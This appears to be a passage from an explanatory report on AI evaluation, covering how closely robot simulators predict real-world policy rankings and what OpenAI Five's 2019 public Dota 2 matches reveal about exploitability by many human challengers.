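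Khor and Weng also tested five policies on a real robot walking over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. The simulator contained none of these objects and instead pushed on the robot's ankles and feet. How well it predicted the real ranking depended on what the researchers measured. The simulated ranking matched the real one perfectly when the score combined posture, joint movement and staying upright, but the correlation was −0.3 when the score measured only the steadiness of the torso.

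Khor and Weng improved the weaker predictions with a deliberately pessimistic estimate. This estimate is the lowest average reward the robot could get if it spent more of its time, up to a fixed limit, in states where it had done badly. Using it raised the correlation for the 13 versions to as much as 0.55. But the improvement depended on the limit, and they have no reliable way to choose the best one in advance.

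Most other recent comparisons use robot policies that follow written commands. A tester can ask these policies to do a task, so they serve here only as examples of how to compare simulation with reality. Jain and colleagues turned short videos of real scenes into simulated ones and found an average correlation of 0.9. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated scores for picking up objects and results from 752 real tasks. Its results for opening and closing things are less certain because there were fewer real trials.

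The choice of simulator makes a large difference. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators using the same five policies, with 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The average correlations between simulated and real results were 0.40, 0.73 and 0.79. These estimates are uncertain despite the thousands of runs, because only five policies were tested. A single correlation of 0.79 from five policies is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.98.

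Of the changes tested in the same comparison, unfamiliar objects hurt the policies' performance most on real robots. Only the simulator with the highest correlation reproduced this. In another, rearranging the objects hurt performance more, so a tester using it to look for weaknesses would have focused on rearrangement instead of unfamiliar objects.

Standard simulators can do especially badly with flexible objects. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), a standard simulator's results had a correlation of only 0.24 with real results on a rope task, against 0.65 for pushing a rigid block. The paper's own simulator, built from images of the real scene, tracked the policies' progress through training much more closely. One policy's success rate at packing toys peaked at 5,000 training iterations and had dropped sharply by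 7,000, both in simulation and reality.

Some simulators underestimate policies. In *DREAM* (2026), the simulator ranked three policies in the same order as real trials did on both tasks, but in all but one case its success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low. *X2Real* (2026) describes a policy that put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones. The policy, which had trained on no simulated data, did the task differently in the two settings, so even similar scores don't show that the simulator tested the same skill.

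A little fine-tuning in the simulator can help a policy trained on real robots handle the simulator's unfamiliar images. In the comparison of three simulators, it raised the best average correlation from 0.79 to 0.88. But the fine-tuned weights differ from those that run on the robot, and too much fine-tuning may teach the policy fixed movements that hide its weaknesses.

Researchers who know the simulated results may also judge the real ones more generously. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) guarded against this by sending four versions of a policy to an evaluator who did not know how they had done in simulation. The results of the 250 real runs agreed well with those of 5,000 simulated episodes.

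### OpenAI Five against the public

An agent that plays a video game can train in the real game, so the main change when it is put to use is its opponents. OpenAI Five controlled a whole team in Dota 2, where two teams of five try to destroy the main building in each other's base. It learned by self-play, partly against earlier versions of itself. On 13 April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none.

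Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such a match shows that the agent is highly skilled, but not that it can handle everything people might try. OpenAI therefore let the public play against it from 18 to 21 April. The agent won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. Its 42 losses were to 29 different teams.

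People abandoned 3,140 of the games counted as wins for OpenAI Five, sometimes right after choosing their characters. Leaving these out lowers the win rate only to 99.0%. That figure may slightly understate how well OpenAI Five played, because people often gave up when they were losing.

OpenAI Five first lost after 459 games. According to ONE Esports' *openais bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in dota 2*, the winners were Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. One team later won ten games in a row by split-pushing, or attacking several parts of the map at once. OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles, so split-pushing may have worked by avoiding them.

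Ten wins in a row would have been virtually impossible for a team with the average challenger's 0.6% chance of winning, so that team was either far stronger than the others or had found a real weakness. The overall win rate hardly reflects this because it averages over everyone who chose to play, while exploitability depends on the best opponent.

According to the paper, the other 28 winning teams had only 32 wins between them, so at most four can have won more than once. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that three of them won three games in a row, but the 28 teams would then have had at least 34 wins.

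### What many challengers can find

Thousands of people can think of ideas that a small laboratory team may not, and they can copy each other's discoveries. They don't need to know how the agent was trained. After OG's defeat, Irpan (2019), in *openai finals*, predicted that the number of challengers would matter more than their skill and that someone would find an easy trick. Irpan also quotes an OG player who expected to win one game in five, and to win very reliably after 50 games of practice.

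The public matches only partly support Irpan's prediction. The ten wins in a row suggest that persistence and a good strategy could succeed. But GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that only 115 players beat OpenAI Five and that 63% of them were in the game's top rank, so skill mattered. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that players had worked together to list its weaknesses but had found no trick that was easy to carry out.

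Four days of public play can't rule out such a trick. If one team in 10,000 would have thought of it, there was only about a 27% chance that any of the 3,193 teams did. The public also missed KataGo's misjudgement of rings for years, although a person can exploit it. A trained attacker can play far more games than the public and improve after each one, though it may miss strategies that occur easily to people.

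The public matches were also too easy to show how much better an agent could play. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of them, which left almost no room for a better agent to score higher. A second agent, which OpenAI trained from scratch with the final version of its methods, won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five.

The record also cannot show which skills OpenAI Five had. A game lasts about 45 minutes and involves some 20,000 decisions, so a win may come from planning, teamwork, precise timing or a good choice of characters. OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than a typical person's 250, and received all the visible information at once, while people have to click around the map to find it. Hand-written rules set the order in which it bought items. The matches allowed only 17 of the game's 117 characters.

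After the matches, OpenAI still planned to investigate how much OpenAI Five relied on long-term decisions and how much on quick reactions. To separate the two, a tester could start many games from the same saved position and vary only the agent's reaction time. If the agent still won with much slower reactions, speed alone could not explain its success from that position.
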